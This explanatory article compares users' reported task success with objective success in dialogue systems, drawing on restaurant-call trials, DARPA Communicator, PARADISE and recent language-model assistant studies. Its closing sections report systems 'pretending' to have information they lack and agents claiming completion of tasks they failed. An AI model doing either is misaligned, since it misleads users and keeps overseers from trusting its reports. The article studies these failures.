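# Perceived and objective task success in dialogue systems: how they diverge and what rewarding each one encourages

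## What do perceived and objective task success measure?

A task-oriented dialogue system converses with people to help them complete a specific task, such as finding a hotel, choosing a film or looking up a bus. A chatbot, by contrast, is built mainly to hold a conversation. Developers can check whether a task-oriented system succeeded in two ways. *Perceived success*, which many papers call subjective success, is what the user reports when asked after the conversation. *Objective success* is judged by comparing the system's outputs or actions with the *recorded goal*, a written statement of what the user should obtain. The two measures often disagree, most often because the user reports success in a conversation that did not meet the recorded goal. The difference matters because many dialogue systems learn by trial and error, using one of these measures as the score.

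### One restaurant call

Several studies on this subject come from the University of Cambridge, where engineers ran telephone systems that recommend local restaurants. The system in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) covered about 150 venues, each with six attributes, or *slots*. Callers could narrow the search by area, price range and type of food, then ask for the phone number, address and postcode of a venue the system offered.

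To test such a system, experimenters pay people to call it and give each caller a task. In a talk under the same title, Su (2017) described a call in which the task was to find a cheap Chinese restaurant in the west of the city and get its phone number and address. The caller asked for a cheap Chinese restaurant and, when the system asked which part of the city, said the west. The system offered Yim Wah, the caller asked for the address, and the system read it out. The caller then said thank you and goodbye.

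A chain of components produces the system's side of such a call. A speech recogniser turns the caller's voice into text, sometimes with mistakes. In Su's illustration, it transcribes "somewhere in the west" as "somewhere in the wet". Another component keeps a running estimate of what the caller wants in each slot, and there it still gives the west a probability of 94 percent. The *dialogue policy* then uses that estimate to choose the next move, such as asking for the area, confirming a value or offering a venue. The remaining components put the move into words and speak them.

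### Objective success

Every objective measure needs a recorded goal, but laboratories have differed over what counts as meeting it.

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000) describes NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey built at AT&T Labs. Its database had three slots: activity, location and time of day. The paper's measure, Binary Completion, scores a call 1 if the database query used exactly the values in the task description, and −1 otherwise. One task placed the caller in the town of Stanhope, wanting to see its historic sites that morning. In one printed call, the speech recogniser never returned "Stanhope" when NJFun asked about the town. NJFun puts a wildcard in place of any missing value, so it searched the whole state and announced 11 historic sites open in the morning. The call failed because the query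 had no town in it, and the caller's own feedback was "bad". A measure of this kind records whether the system understood the request, but not what happens after the query, such as the caller mishearing the answer.

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues at Cambridge judged task success by what the system told the caller. *Partial completion* requires the system to name a venue that matches the task, and *full completion* also requires it to give every detail the task asked for. Their sample task is to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode.

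Partial and full completion can be far apart, as one of Gašić and colleagues' transcripts illustrates. On 29 May a caller asked for a pub with a television, and the system named The Avery. When the caller asked whether it allowed children, the system gave a phone number. Later it said the caller was looking for a French restaurant. Gašić and colleagues present the call as an example of failure, and it also fails on full completion if the task asked for an address and postcode. But The Avery does allow children, as the system told another caller on 4 June, so the May call counts as a success if partial completion is taken literally.

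In *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2011), Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues counted a dialogue as successful only if the system offered a matching venue and gave all the requested information. They attributed their low success rates partly to this strict rule. They wrote that most published evaluations accept much less, such as the call ending without the user hanging up, or the system offering some venue or bus time, whether or not the user wanted it. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how success was defined.

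All of these rules return a yes or a no. An older measure gives partial credit and also allows for luck. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a general framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, and its measure of task success is the kappa statistic, which other researchers had used to measure agreement between two people sorting items into categories. Here one "person" is the set of actual calls and the other is the answer key. For each task the key lists every slot with its correct value. The formula is

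κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of slot values, over all the calls, that agree with the key. P(E) is the proportion that would agree by chance, estimated by squaring each possible value's share of all the entries in the keys and adding up the squares. The shares are squared because the guess and the key are treated as two independent draws. If a value makes up a tenth of the entries, a guess with the same frequencies and the key will both have that value one time in a hundred. Kappa is 1 when every value agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

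Walker and colleagues calculate kappa on invented data for a train timetable service with four slots: departure city, arrival city, morning or evening, and departure time. A hundred calls give 400 slot values. With system A, 318 values match the key, so P(A) is 318/400 = 0.795. The frequencies in the keys give P(E) = 0.079, so kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777. System B gets 236 values right, and its kappa is 0.555.

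The correction for chance has more effect when each slot is scored separately. System A gets morning or evening right in 85 calls out of 100. The keys are split evenly between the two, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70. It gets the departure city right in only 78 calls, but there are four cities, so chance agreement is 0.265 and kappa is again 0.70. Each of the four slots taken alone gives a kappa of about 0.70, yet the pooled figure is 0.777. Walker and colleagues explain in a footnote that putting all the slots in one table makes P(E) smaller and so inflates kappa, at least when the system seldom confuses a value of one slot with a value of another.

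Kappa depends only on the outcome at the end of the call. If the system first mishears Torino as Trento and the caller corrects it, the error does not lower kappa. PARADISE instead counts the repair as a cost, along with measures such as the number of utterances. Kappa also treats all correct answers as equal, even when one is better than another, such as an express train rather than a local one. Walker and colleagues list this as a limitation.

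*Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998), by the same group, studied working systems, so the researchers needed to know which values had actually reached the caller. One system read people their e-mail over the telephone, and a typical task was to find out the time and place of a meeting. After each call, users typed what they had learned into a web form, and the researchers combined these entries with the system's log to compute kappa. Even this objective measure therefore rests partly on what users reported, but they reported facts the researchers could check, such as a meeting time, rather than opinions about how the call had gone.

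### Perceived success

Experimenters have asked users for that opinion in several ways. In the 2011 trial by Gašić and colleagues, callers pressed 1 at the end of the call if they were satisfied and 0 otherwise. The paper takes "satisfied" to mean that callers believed "that they had been successful in fulfilling the assigned task". Jurčíček and colleagues took their subjective success rate from the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, by Lemon, Georgila and Henderson, reports a 2006 test of TownInfo, a tourist information system. Users wrote down the name of the hotel, bar or restaurant the system had presented and then answered "Does this item match your search?" NJFun's users filled in a survey that included "Did you complete the task and get the information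 you needed?"

Papers tend to report the answers to these questions under similar names, but the questions cover different things. The TownInfo question is about just the item, so a user who has learned only the place's name can truthfully answer yes. The answer is therefore nearest to partial completion as the user sees it. "All the information you were looking for" is broader because it includes the address and phone number, but it refers to what the user was looking for, which may no longer be what the task sheet specified. The button press, as the paper explains it, refers to the assigned task, so it comes closest to asking the user to estimate full completion. The NJFun question joins two conditions with "and", so it is not obvious how users should answer if they got useful information but not the information in the task.

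The Yim Wah caller's answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The item matches the search, because it is the right sort of restaurant in the right part of town. The caller presumably also found everything they were looking for, since the system answered every request. But the caller did not fulfil the assigned task, which included getting a phone number. Asked about the task, a caller who looked back at it before answering would press 0, and one who had forgotten about the phone number would press 1.

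The word "satisfied" in the Cambridge instruction also confuses perceived success with general satisfaction with the system. Someone can believe that a call achieved its purpose and still have found it slow and irritating. Researchers usually measure satisfaction separately. Lemon and colleagues had their users rate statements on a five-point scale, for example that it was easy to get the information they wanted or that they would like to use the system regularly. Eighteen people held 180 dialogues with two versions of TownInfo, one with a hand-written dialogue policy and one with a learned policy. Perceived task completion was significantly higher with the learned policy, at 81.8 percent compared with 67.6 percent for the hand-written one. The average preference rating was slightly lower with the learned policy, at 2.67 compared with 2.75, but that difference was not statistically significant.

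PARADISE separates user satisfaction from task success by using task success and dialogue costs to predict satisfaction. In the e-mail study, Walker and colleagues measured satisfaction by adding up the answers to nine questions, including ones about the voice, the pace and whether the system behaved as the user expected. A separate yes-or-no question asked whether users thought they had completed the task. Three factors predicted satisfaction: perceived completion, the length of the call and how well the recogniser had worked, which had the largest weight. The equation included perceived completion but not kappa, and Walker and colleagues explain that users' perceptions sometimes differed from kappa. More recently, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* treated task completion as one of six aspects on which annotators rated dialogues, along with relevance,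 interestingness, understanding, efficiency and interest arousal. In what follows, perceived success means only the user's report that the task succeeded.

### Four combinations

Each verdict can be success or failure, so every call with both verdicts falls into one of four cells.

| | Recorded goal met | Recorded goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| **User reports success** | agreed success | false success |
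| **User reports failure** | false failure | agreed failure |

"False" here means at odds with the recorded goal. Whether the user or the recorded goal is the better guide to what happened is a separate question.

The Yim Wah call is a false success. Su marks it as an objective failure because the caller never got the phone number, and as a subjective success because the system provided everything the caller asked for. The system made no apparent mistake, since it found the right restaurant and answered the caller's one question, but the caller forgot to ask for the phone number. Su, Gašić and Young say that tasks often fail this way. According to them, the objective criterion has to be strict because experimenters want the hired callers to exercise the system properly, so a caller's lapse counts as a failure of the dialogue.

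Judged by partial completion, however, the same call is an agreed success, because the system named a matching venue. It is presumably also an agreed success if judged as NJFun's designers judged their calls, by whether the query carried the right values, here cheap, Chinese and west. Kappa works from a proportion. If the task is counted as five slots, three for the search and two for the details, four of the five are right, so P(A) for this call is 0.8. Any count of false successes therefore depends on the objective rule as well as on the callers.

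### Where the recorded goal comes from

In a laboratory trial, the goal is on record because the experimenters wrote it. Jurčíček and colleagues used a program that drew constraints at random from the system's domain and turned them into a written task. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, saw the task on a web page with the telephone number to call. At the end of the call, the system gave out a code that linked the worker's feedback to the right log. The goals can be fairly elaborate. *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* reports a 2013 trial by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues in which some tasks asked callers to find a restaurant that did not exist and gave them an alternative, such as Chinese food instead of Vietnamese. Other tasks told callers to turn down the first offer and ask whether there was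 anything else.

Experimenters can also replace human callers with a *simulated user*. This program generates its own goal at the start of each dialogue, so the experimenters know exactly what it is.

Someone who calls a restaurant system because they are hungry has no task sheet. Their goal is in their head, may be vague, and may change when the system reports that there is no cheap Thai place nearby. Walker's group concluded in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* (1997) that task success is an objective measure only if the user's goal is well defined when the dialogue begins. Controlled experiments meet that condition, but in field studies somebody has to judge subjectively whether the user accomplished the task. The user is the obvious person to ask, but real users are often unwilling to stay on the line for a question, and Su, Gašić and Young observe that many hang up once they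 have the information they need.

A partial substitute is an algorithm by Jurčíček and colleagues that reconstructs a goal from the log of the call. If a caller asks for a cheap coffee shop, "cheap" and "coffee shop" become part of the goal, and if the caller changes their mind, the algorithm registers a new goal. The researchers then scored each call against both the reconstructed goal and the assigned one. Scoring against the reconstructed goal would presumably count the Yim Wah call as a success, since the caller never mentioned a phone number. This is a sensible way to judge the system's conduct, but it cannot recover a need that the caller never voiced. It also depends on an accurate record of what the caller said, for which the researchers relied on paid workers to transcribe the recordings.

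### Reward and dialogue policy

The missing goal becomes a serious difficulty when the system is supposed to learn. Formally, a dialogue policy is a mapping from the state of the conversation, meaning whatever the system retains about the call so far, to the next action. Designers can write this mapping by hand, or they can let the system find it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts the policy so as to make the expected total reward as large as possible. The usual reward for a whole dialogue, in the form Su, Gašić and Young give it, is

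R = 20 × 1(success) − N

where 1(success) equals 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of turns. The deduction of one point per turn favours short calls. Lemon and colleagues used 100 in place of 20, but the shape is the same. Dialogues of this kind typically take six or seven turns and rarely more than 20, so in most calls the success term outweighs everything else the policy could gain or lose by being brief. A successful call of six turns earns 14 points, and a failed one of the same length earns −6. The formula leaves open whose verdict sets 1(success). If one counts a turn for each time the caller speaks, the Yim Wah call has four turns. It earns 16 points on the caller's verdict and −4 on the recorded goal.

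## How often do the two verdicts disagree, and in which direction?

In the trial with the most complete figures, callers' judgments didn't match the objective result in about three dialogues out of ten, often enough for the choice of reward to matter. Almost nine in ten of these mismatches were false successes, in which the caller reported success but the recorded goal was not met. In other trials, which had different callers, tasks and ways of checking, the gap between reported and objective success ranged from almost nothing to more than 35 percentage points.

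### Three policies on the telephone

The most complete figures come from the 2011 trial in which Gašić and colleagues let a Cambridge telephone system learn its policy from live callers. Over 24 days, 252 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk held 2,960 rated dialogues with it, an average of just under 12 each, with a limit of 40. The system had information about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars, with up to ten attributes for each. A program generated the tasks at random.

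The researchers ran two smaller trials for comparison. In one, with 114 calls, the system chose its actions at random. In the other, with 466 calls, it followed a policy it had learned beforehand from a simulated user. Objective success here means full completion.

| | Random policy | Policy learned online | Policy trained on a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers reporting success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
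| Full completion | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Chance of a success report when the task was complete | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance of a success report when the task was incomplete | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Reported success exceeded full completion under all three policies, by 19, 23 and 22 percentage points. Developers who looked only at the callers' reports would have greatly overestimated each system, but they would still have ranked the three policies correctly, with roughly the right gaps between them. For example, the policy trained on a simulated user beat the random one by 49 points on reported success and by 46 points on full completion.

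Callers who had completed the task usually said so. Callers who had not were much less consistent, and they were more likely to report success when the policy was better. Gašić and colleagues think failures are harder to notice when the system otherwise behaves sensibly. The policy may not be the whole cause, because the three trials were separate sets of calls and the speech recogniser did slightly better with the trained policies. It got 25 percent of words wrong with the random policy, 23 percent in the online trial and 21 percent with the simulator-trained policy.

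The online column also averages over a policy that started out random and changed after every dialogue. Its 0.57 therefore combines early calls, when the system behaved oddly, with later ones, when it had become competent.

### The four combinations in a hundred dialogues

Gašić and colleagues do not report how many dialogues fell into each of the four combinations of verdicts, but the numbers can be calculated from their table. Of every 100 dialogues in the online trial, 53.8 met the recorded goal. Callers reported success in 94 percent of these, which makes 50.6 agreed successes and 3.2 false failures. Callers also reported success in 57 percent of the 46.2 dialogues that did not meet the goal, which makes 26.3 false successes and 19.9 agreed failures. The agreed and false successes add up to 76.9, which matches the reported rate in the table.

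The same arithmetic for the other two policies gives a rate of reported success that differs from the printed rate by about a point, so those columns are approximate.

| Out of 100 dialogues (calculated) | Random policy | Policy learned online | Policy trained on a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed success | 14 | 51 | 60 |
| False success | 21 | 26 | 25 |
| False failure | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Agreed failure | 61 | 20 | 12 |

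These counts and the ratios below are calculated from the published table; Gašić and colleagues did not report them. In the online trial, about a third of the reported successes were incomplete (26.3 out of 76.9), and false success was about eight times as common as false failure (26.3 against 3.2). The two verdicts agreed in about 70 percent of dialogues (50.6 plus 19.9), and a published count supports this total. Before retraining a policy on reliable ratings only, the researchers compared ratings with full completion in 1,952 of the dialogues, and the two matched in 1,362, or 70 percent.

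The number of false successes per hundred dialogues hardly changed between policies (21, 26 and 25), even though the chance that a caller reported success on an incomplete task rose from 0.26 to 0.68. Better policies left fewer incomplete tasks to misjudge, which roughly offset this rise.

The reliability of a single report did change a good deal. Under the random policy, 60 percent of reported successes were false, compared with 29 percent under the simulator-trained policy. The random policy completed so few tasks that even a modest rate of mistaken reports produced more false successes than true ones. Reports of failure, by contrast, were most reliable under the random policy, where only about one in 18 was wrong, compared with one in seven in the online trial and one in four under the simulator-trained policy. A report of failure is therefore strong evidence of failure when the system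 is bad and weaker evidence when it is good.

These results depend on the strict rule, which counts only full completion as objective success. The partial completion rate was higher than the full completion rate throughout the online trial, so the gap between reported and objective success would be smaller if naming a matching venue were enough.

### False failure

False failure, where a caller reports failure although the task was complete, is the rarer error. It occurred in 6 percent of completed tasks under both trained policies and 20 percent under the random policy. Gašić and colleagues take the higher figure to mean that people tend to mark a call as a failure if the system behaves irrationally, even when it has given them everything they needed.

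That may be right, but the 20 percent is based on very few calls. The random policy fully completed 17.7 percent of its 114 calls, or about 20, and 20 percent of those is four. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for four out of 20 is about 6 to 44 percent, so the difference from the trained policies could almost be due to chance.

Jurčíček and colleagues looked for both errors in the trial described below by inspecting 30 dialogues that callers had rated. Every dialogue rated as a failure had failed, but many rated as successes should have counted as failures, and the researchers concluded that users are "overly optimistic in their ratings". A sample of 30 could easily miss a rare error. At the online trial's rate of about three false failures per hundred dialogues, it would contain about one on average, and none more than a third of the time.

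### Crowd workers and local recruits

Many trials publish an overall rate for each verdict but not how the verdicts compare call by call. The difference between the two rates is still informative. Agreed successes count towards both rates and cancel out, which leaves

reported success − objective success = false success − false failure

A gap of 30 points means at least 30 false successes in every 100 dialogues, and more if there were any false failures. A gap of zero does not mean the verdicts agreed, since ten false successes and ten false failures would also produce it.

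Jurčíček and colleagues published rates of this kind for two groups of callers. They paid 140 Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents a call and 17 people in Cambridge 80 cents a call. The Cambridge recruits had each agreed to make 15 to 40 calls, and they made 24 on average. Half of the Mechanical Turk workers made fewer than three calls, but three made more than 40, so a few workers supplied a large share of that group's ratings.

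Both groups used three versions of the restaurant system. A speech recogniser can return several ranked guesses at what a caller said. The "top guess" version used only the highest-ranked guess, and the "full list" version used them all. The "learned wording" version also used the full list, and phrased its replies with a component trained by reinforcement learning. The last two columns show scores for the same calls against the assigned goal and the reconstructed one.

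| Callers and version | Calls | Reported success | Assigned goal met | Reconstructed goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, full list | 403 | 64.3% | 28.8% | 44.8% |
| Crowd workers, top guess | 390 | 67.4% | 36.7% | 51.5% |
| Crowd workers, learned wording | 130 | 56.2% | 37.7% | 55.9% |
| Cambridge recruits, full list | 199 | 65.3% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Cambridge recruits, top guess | 108 | 62.0% | 38.9% | 42.5% |
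| Cambridge recruits, learned wording | 101 | 60.4% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

Across the three versions combined, the crowd workers reported success in 64 percent of calls and the Cambridge recruits in 63 percent. But the crowd workers met the assigned goal in only 33 percent of calls, against 45 percent for the recruits. Reported success exceeded objective success by 31 points for the crowd workers and 18 for the recruits. By the formula above, at least 48 percent of the crowd workers' reported successes missed the assigned goal, compared with the third calculated for the online trial.

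Much of the difference between the groups disappears when the calls are measured against the reconstructed goals. On that standard, the gap between reported and measured success is 15 points for the crowd and 18 for the recruits. This fits the researchers' remark that callers without direct supervision are more likely to stray from the task sheet. That straying doesn't show in the callers' own reports, since both groups reported success equally often.

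Using the reconstructed goal does not close the gap, since about 15 or more calls in every 100 were still false successes. The reported and checked success rates were nearly equal only for the version with learned wording when crowd workers used it, at 56.2 and 55.9 percent. Those rates are based on 130 calls, and each has a margin of error of about eight points.

The verdicts also disagreed about which version was best. In both groups, the learned-wording version had the lowest rate of reported success but the highest rate on both objective measures. Its advantage over the full-list version on reconstructed goals was statistically significant in both groups. The difference in reported success between these two versions was small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that callers' reports failed to reflect an improvement than that callers preferred the worse system. The online trial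 did not have this problem because its policies differed by far more.

In these calls, the recogniser got 54 percent of the crowd workers' words wrong and 57 percent of the recruits', partly because its developers had built it on high-quality audio and the calls came over the telephone. About two thirds of callers still reported success.

*Final evaluation of CLASSiC TownInfo and Appointment Scheduling systems* (Hastie, Jurcicek and colleagues, 2011) describes a wider set of tests from CLASSiC, a European research project on spoken dialogue. The restaurant tests collected 2,046 dialogues. These seem to include the Cambridge recruits' calls, since the project compared the same features and reported the same 60 to 65 percent perceived success in its main trial of February 2011, so they are not wholly separate evidence. They do add a measure of partial completion, which only requires the right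 venue. Every objective measure was much lower than perceived success, and forgotten phone numbers cannot explain the gap for partial completion.

When the project later retrained the recogniser on the calls it had collected, the share of wrong words fell to 26 percent and perceived success rose to 88 percent. So callers' reports respond to large changes in quality, even if they are well above the objective rate.

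### Planning air travel

The Cambridge callers were looking for a pub or restaurant that they did not intend to visit. Callers in the Communicator programme, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had the longer task of planning air trips by telephone, using systems from up to nine research groups. In 2000, paid callers each tried every system once, working through seven set itineraries and then two trips of their own choosing. In 2001, frequent travellers each used a single system repeatedly, and more than half of the calls were for trips they meant to take.

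*Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) describes a questionnaire that asked callers after each call, "Were you able to complete your entire task?" Annotators who had not made the call then judged whether the task was completed. In 2000 these annotators worked at AT&T. In 2001 they came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and from the research groups, so some developers were judging calls to their own systems.

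Stallard's *Evaluation Results for the Talk’n’Travel System* reports both perceived and objective success rates for BBN Technologies' own system, based on 78 sessions from the 2000 trial. Callers said they had completed the task in 80.5 percent of sessions, the highest figure among the nine systems, which averaged 62.0 percent. Logs compared with the assigned itineraries showed that callers had completed the required trip in 70.5 percent of sessions and a different trip in another 11.5 percent (nine sessions).

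Whether these callers overstated their success depends on how one counts the nine sessions. If only the required trip counts, reported success is 10 points too high. If any completed trip counts, the checked rate is 82.0 percent and the callers understated their success very slightly. Stallard describes the two results as close, using the 82.0 percent total that includes the different trips. The callers who booked the wrong trip may well have reported success, since they hung up with a flight booked, but the published rates are not enough to confirm this.

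Sanders and Le give no disagreement rate for the programme as a whole, but they infer that callers overstated their success on their first calls in 2000. Those calls used what should have been the easiest itinerary. The annotators' completion rate for it was out of line with the rates for the other itineraries, while the callers' own reports were close to those for trips they chose themselves.

In the 2001 trial, a badly explained question could also produce disagreement in the other direction. The researchers wanted callers to answer yes if they had found suitable flights, even if they had failed to get a hotel or a rental car, but the instructions did not make this clear, and callers wrote in to ask. Someone who had booked flights but no hotel could truthfully answer that they had not completed their "entire task", which is a false failure by the researchers' intended standard.

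Sanders and Le replaced the callers' answers with the annotators' verdicts for all calls before about July 1. This reversed the verdict in 48 calls, less than 4 percent of the year's total. Only the early calls could change, so the rate of disagreement among them must have been higher than that share. Any later comparison of the 2001 verdicts also understates the disagreement, because for part of the year it compares the annotators with themselves.

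Even so, a difference remains, and Sanders, Le and Garofolo found in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data* that it occurs mainly in calls with many recognition errors. They fitted straight lines to completion and word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser inserted, dropped or got wrong, divided by the number the caller spoke. In 2001, every extra ten points of word error went with a fall of 6.7 points in the annotators' completion rate but only 4.7 points in the callers'. The two falls were closer in 2000, at 9.1 and 8.4 points.

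This need not conflict with the Cambridge result that callers overlook failures more often when the system is good. The Cambridge figures give the chance of a false success when the task has failed, whereas the Communicator lines describe all calls. Calls with many recognition errors fail more often, so false successes can be more common among them even if callers judge each failure somewhat more harshly.

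The 2001 questionnaires give a further hint that callers, rather than annotators, were overlooking failures. Callers rated how far the system had behaved as they expected, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.85 in calls that callers reported as failures and 2.18 in calls that annotators judged to be failures, so the second group included some calls that had seemed fairly normal to the caller.

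Perceived success rates in the Communicator papers are easy to mistake for objective ones. In *DARPA Communicator*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues tabulate "corrected task completion" for the 1,242 dialogues of 2001: callers completed nothing in 18.6 percent, only the flights in 55.9 percent, and everything, including any car and hotel, in 25.5 percent. The researchers derived these figures from the callers' own statements about what the trip required and what they had completed, so the figures cannot be used to check the callers' judgments.

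Payment may also have affected the reports. The organisers of the 2000 trial had worried that people were not seriously trying to finish their tasks, so in 2001 callers received a bonus for completing an itinerary (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002, *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*). The bonus would have encouraged callers to keep trying and, if it depended on their word, to report success. None of the Cambridge papers mentions such a bonus.

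### A Danish bank

Larsen's *Combining Objective and Subjective Data in Evaluation of Spoken Dialogues* also suggests that users' opinions follow recognition errors only loosely, although its results concern general attitudes and not reported success. In a field trial of a telephone banking service in Denmark, 320 people made two calls each from wherever they liked, then rated the service on about 25 statements from 1 to 7. Larsen matched each questionnaire to the logs of that person's calls.

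The average rating was 5.6, and it hardly changed as recognition accuracy fell from perfect to about 70 percent. Accuracy of 90 percent meant roughly one error over the two calls, so people at 70 percent had encountered several. Larsen suggests that users tolerated the errors partly because the system repeated back what it had understood as it went along, which made errors obvious and easy to correct. Attitudes dropped when accuracy was below 70 percent, but fewer than 25 people experienced this, so the drop is poorly measured. Larsen adds that the answers of people for whom the recogniser had almost entirely failed are hard to believe, and that the logs can be used to test them.

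Larsen (2003) argues in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability* that researchers mostly devise their questionnaires ad hoc and rarely validate them. The trials compared above worded their questions differently, so part of the variation between them may come from the wording.

### Programmers and a coding assistant

Language-model assistants take on tasks whose results are harder to check than a restaurant's address. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), programmers used an assistant to judge whether a piece of software meets legal requirements. A non-functional requirement (NFR) concerns a property of a whole system, such as security, rather than a particular function. Programmers usually cannot tell whether software meets such a requirement by running a test.

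The requirements came from HIPAA, the US law that protects health information, and the software was iTrust, an electronic health record system built as a testbed. Two experts independently reviewed the code for each requirement, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded how far the software satisfied each requirement, on four levels from "satisfied" to "denied", along with their reasons and the relevant lines of code. These records form an answer key that serves as the recorded goal.

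The researchers recruited 49 programmers, all with degrees in computing or mathematics and jobs in software engineering, and kept 34 after filtering out poor-quality responses. Each programmer discussed requirements with GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant for an average of about 12 turns. They then rated how much they agreed with its conclusions on a four-point scale.

| Part of the assistant's answer | Programmers' average rating (out of 4) | Score against the experts' answer (out of 1) |
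|---|---|---|
| Level of satisfaction | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

A rating of 3 means "agree", and all three averages are significantly above it. Between 91 and 94 percent of the ratings expressed agreement. In one case the requirement was "The system shall implement procedures for creating passwords." The assistant pointed to a file that handles resetting passwords, not creating them, and the participant strongly agreed. The programmers' highest average rating goes with the lowest accuracy score, and their lowest average goes with a middling one.

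The two columns are not on the same scale, and the size of the gap is uncertain. Level and location are scored with F1, which combines the share of the assistant's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. F1 gives no credit for near misses, so choosing "weakly satisfied" where the experts chose "satisfied" counts as wrong. The score for reasoning measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so 0.520 does not mean half of the reasoning was correct.

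The figure for code location also has a problem. Precision is 0.151 and recall is 0.142, but F1 is 0.203. F1 combines the two and cannot exceed their average when all three cover the same items, so either the researchers averaged the numbers in different ways or one of them is wrong. The assistant did badly at finding the right code by any of these figures.

If 0.381 is treated as roughly the share of correct verdicts on the level of satisfaction, the formula from the Cambridge comparison puts false successes at about half of all answers or more, which would be about twice the rate in the 2011 online trial. The estimate is loose because an F1 score averaged over four levels can be well below the share of correct verdicts when most requirements belong to one level. Also, the programmers rated individual answers, whereas the Cambridge callers rated whole calls.

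Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then used PARADISE, the framework that predicts satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs, to find what predicted the programmers' overall satisfaction. They started with 21 possible predictors and removed the weakest one at a time until three remained. Programmers were more satisfied when the assistant's replies were shorter, when fewer of its turns just supplied information, and when it took the initiative more often. Task success was among the predictors removed, and the researchers conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction.

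The result resembles that of the 1998 e-mail study, in which kappa also dropped out of the equation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The analysis used only 32 dialogues, very few for 21 predictors. Task success was the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134, so it might well have stayed in the equation with a larger sample.

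## Why do the verdicts disagree, and which one is right?

The two verdicts disagree when the user makes a mistake, when the system makes one that the user cannot see, or when the objective check is faulty. Neither verdict is always right. Usually, users can better judge whether a result is what they wanted, while objective checks can better establish whether the information was correct and whether an action took place.

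### Mistakes by the user

Paid callers sometimes forget part of their task, as the Yim Wah caller did. Gašić and colleagues point out that this makes both verdicts unreliable, because the objective one also depends on callers asking for everything on the task sheet. *Learning from Real Users* (2015), another Cambridge study, estimates from experience that paid callers fail to follow the goal exactly at least 20 percent of the time, because they have no real need for the information. If the same rate applied to the 2011 online trial, these callers could account for most of its 26 false successes per hundred dialogues, but the 20 percent is a general estimate, not a count from that trial.

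Some callers may suspect that a call failed and still report success. Su and colleagues suggest that paid callers worry about losing payment and that real users do not want to be impolite. Both motives would produce false successes rather than false failures, which fits the imbalance between the two in the Cambridge data. But forgetting would produce the same imbalance, and Su and colleagues do not measure how much each cause contributes.

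Callers with nothing at stake may also pay less attention. *Answer to Patrick Paroubek*, Blasband's undated reply to another researcher, compares laboratory callers with callers to a system in service. The rate of erroneous confirmations was 15 percent in the laboratory and 3 percent in real use. Blasband lists these under caller behaviour, so they seem to have been callers agreeing to something the system had misheard. People playing with the system accounted for 5 to 10 percent of laboratory use and none of the real use. Blasband gives no number of calls, but if the differences are typical, laboratory trials exaggerate how often users are to blame.

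### Mistakes the user cannot see

Users generally ask for information because they don't have it, so they may not notice when the answer is wrong. *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* (2023) describes an experiment in which twenty employees of a technology company held 99 typed conversations with a hotel and restaurant system. Half had goals that the system could handle, and the other half had vaguer goals that included one or two requests outside its scope. One participant asked whether a restaurant had seating for wheelchair users. The system said yes and offered to book a table, although it had no information about wheelchairs.

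The researchers call such answers "pretending". They found them in 2.4 percent of turns when the goals fitted the system and in 23.6 percent when they did not. Participants could report any significant inconvenience after each conversation, and they complained about irrelevant and repetitive replies but not about pretending. The study was small and used one system that is now old, but it suggests that trials understate invisible errors when experimenters write only tasks the system can do.

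Newer systems also act for the user, for example by sending an e-mail or placing an order, and the user may not see whether the action took place. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine language models on 74 website tasks. Another language model played the users, making each request in the words of a person whose profile it was given and then judging the result. In 800 runs where the agent failed to carry out an action correctly, the simulated users judged the task done in 56 percent of cases when the agent delivered its answer, and in 27 percent after they saw what had changed on the website. The same simulated user judged the same run both times, so the new information is the most likely reason for the drop. Human users might give different figures.

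Agents often make this worse by reporting success themselves. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, agents designed to signal when they have finished claimed completion in 75.8 percent of their failures. The paper also uses the term "false success", but for the agent's claim rather than the user's verdict.

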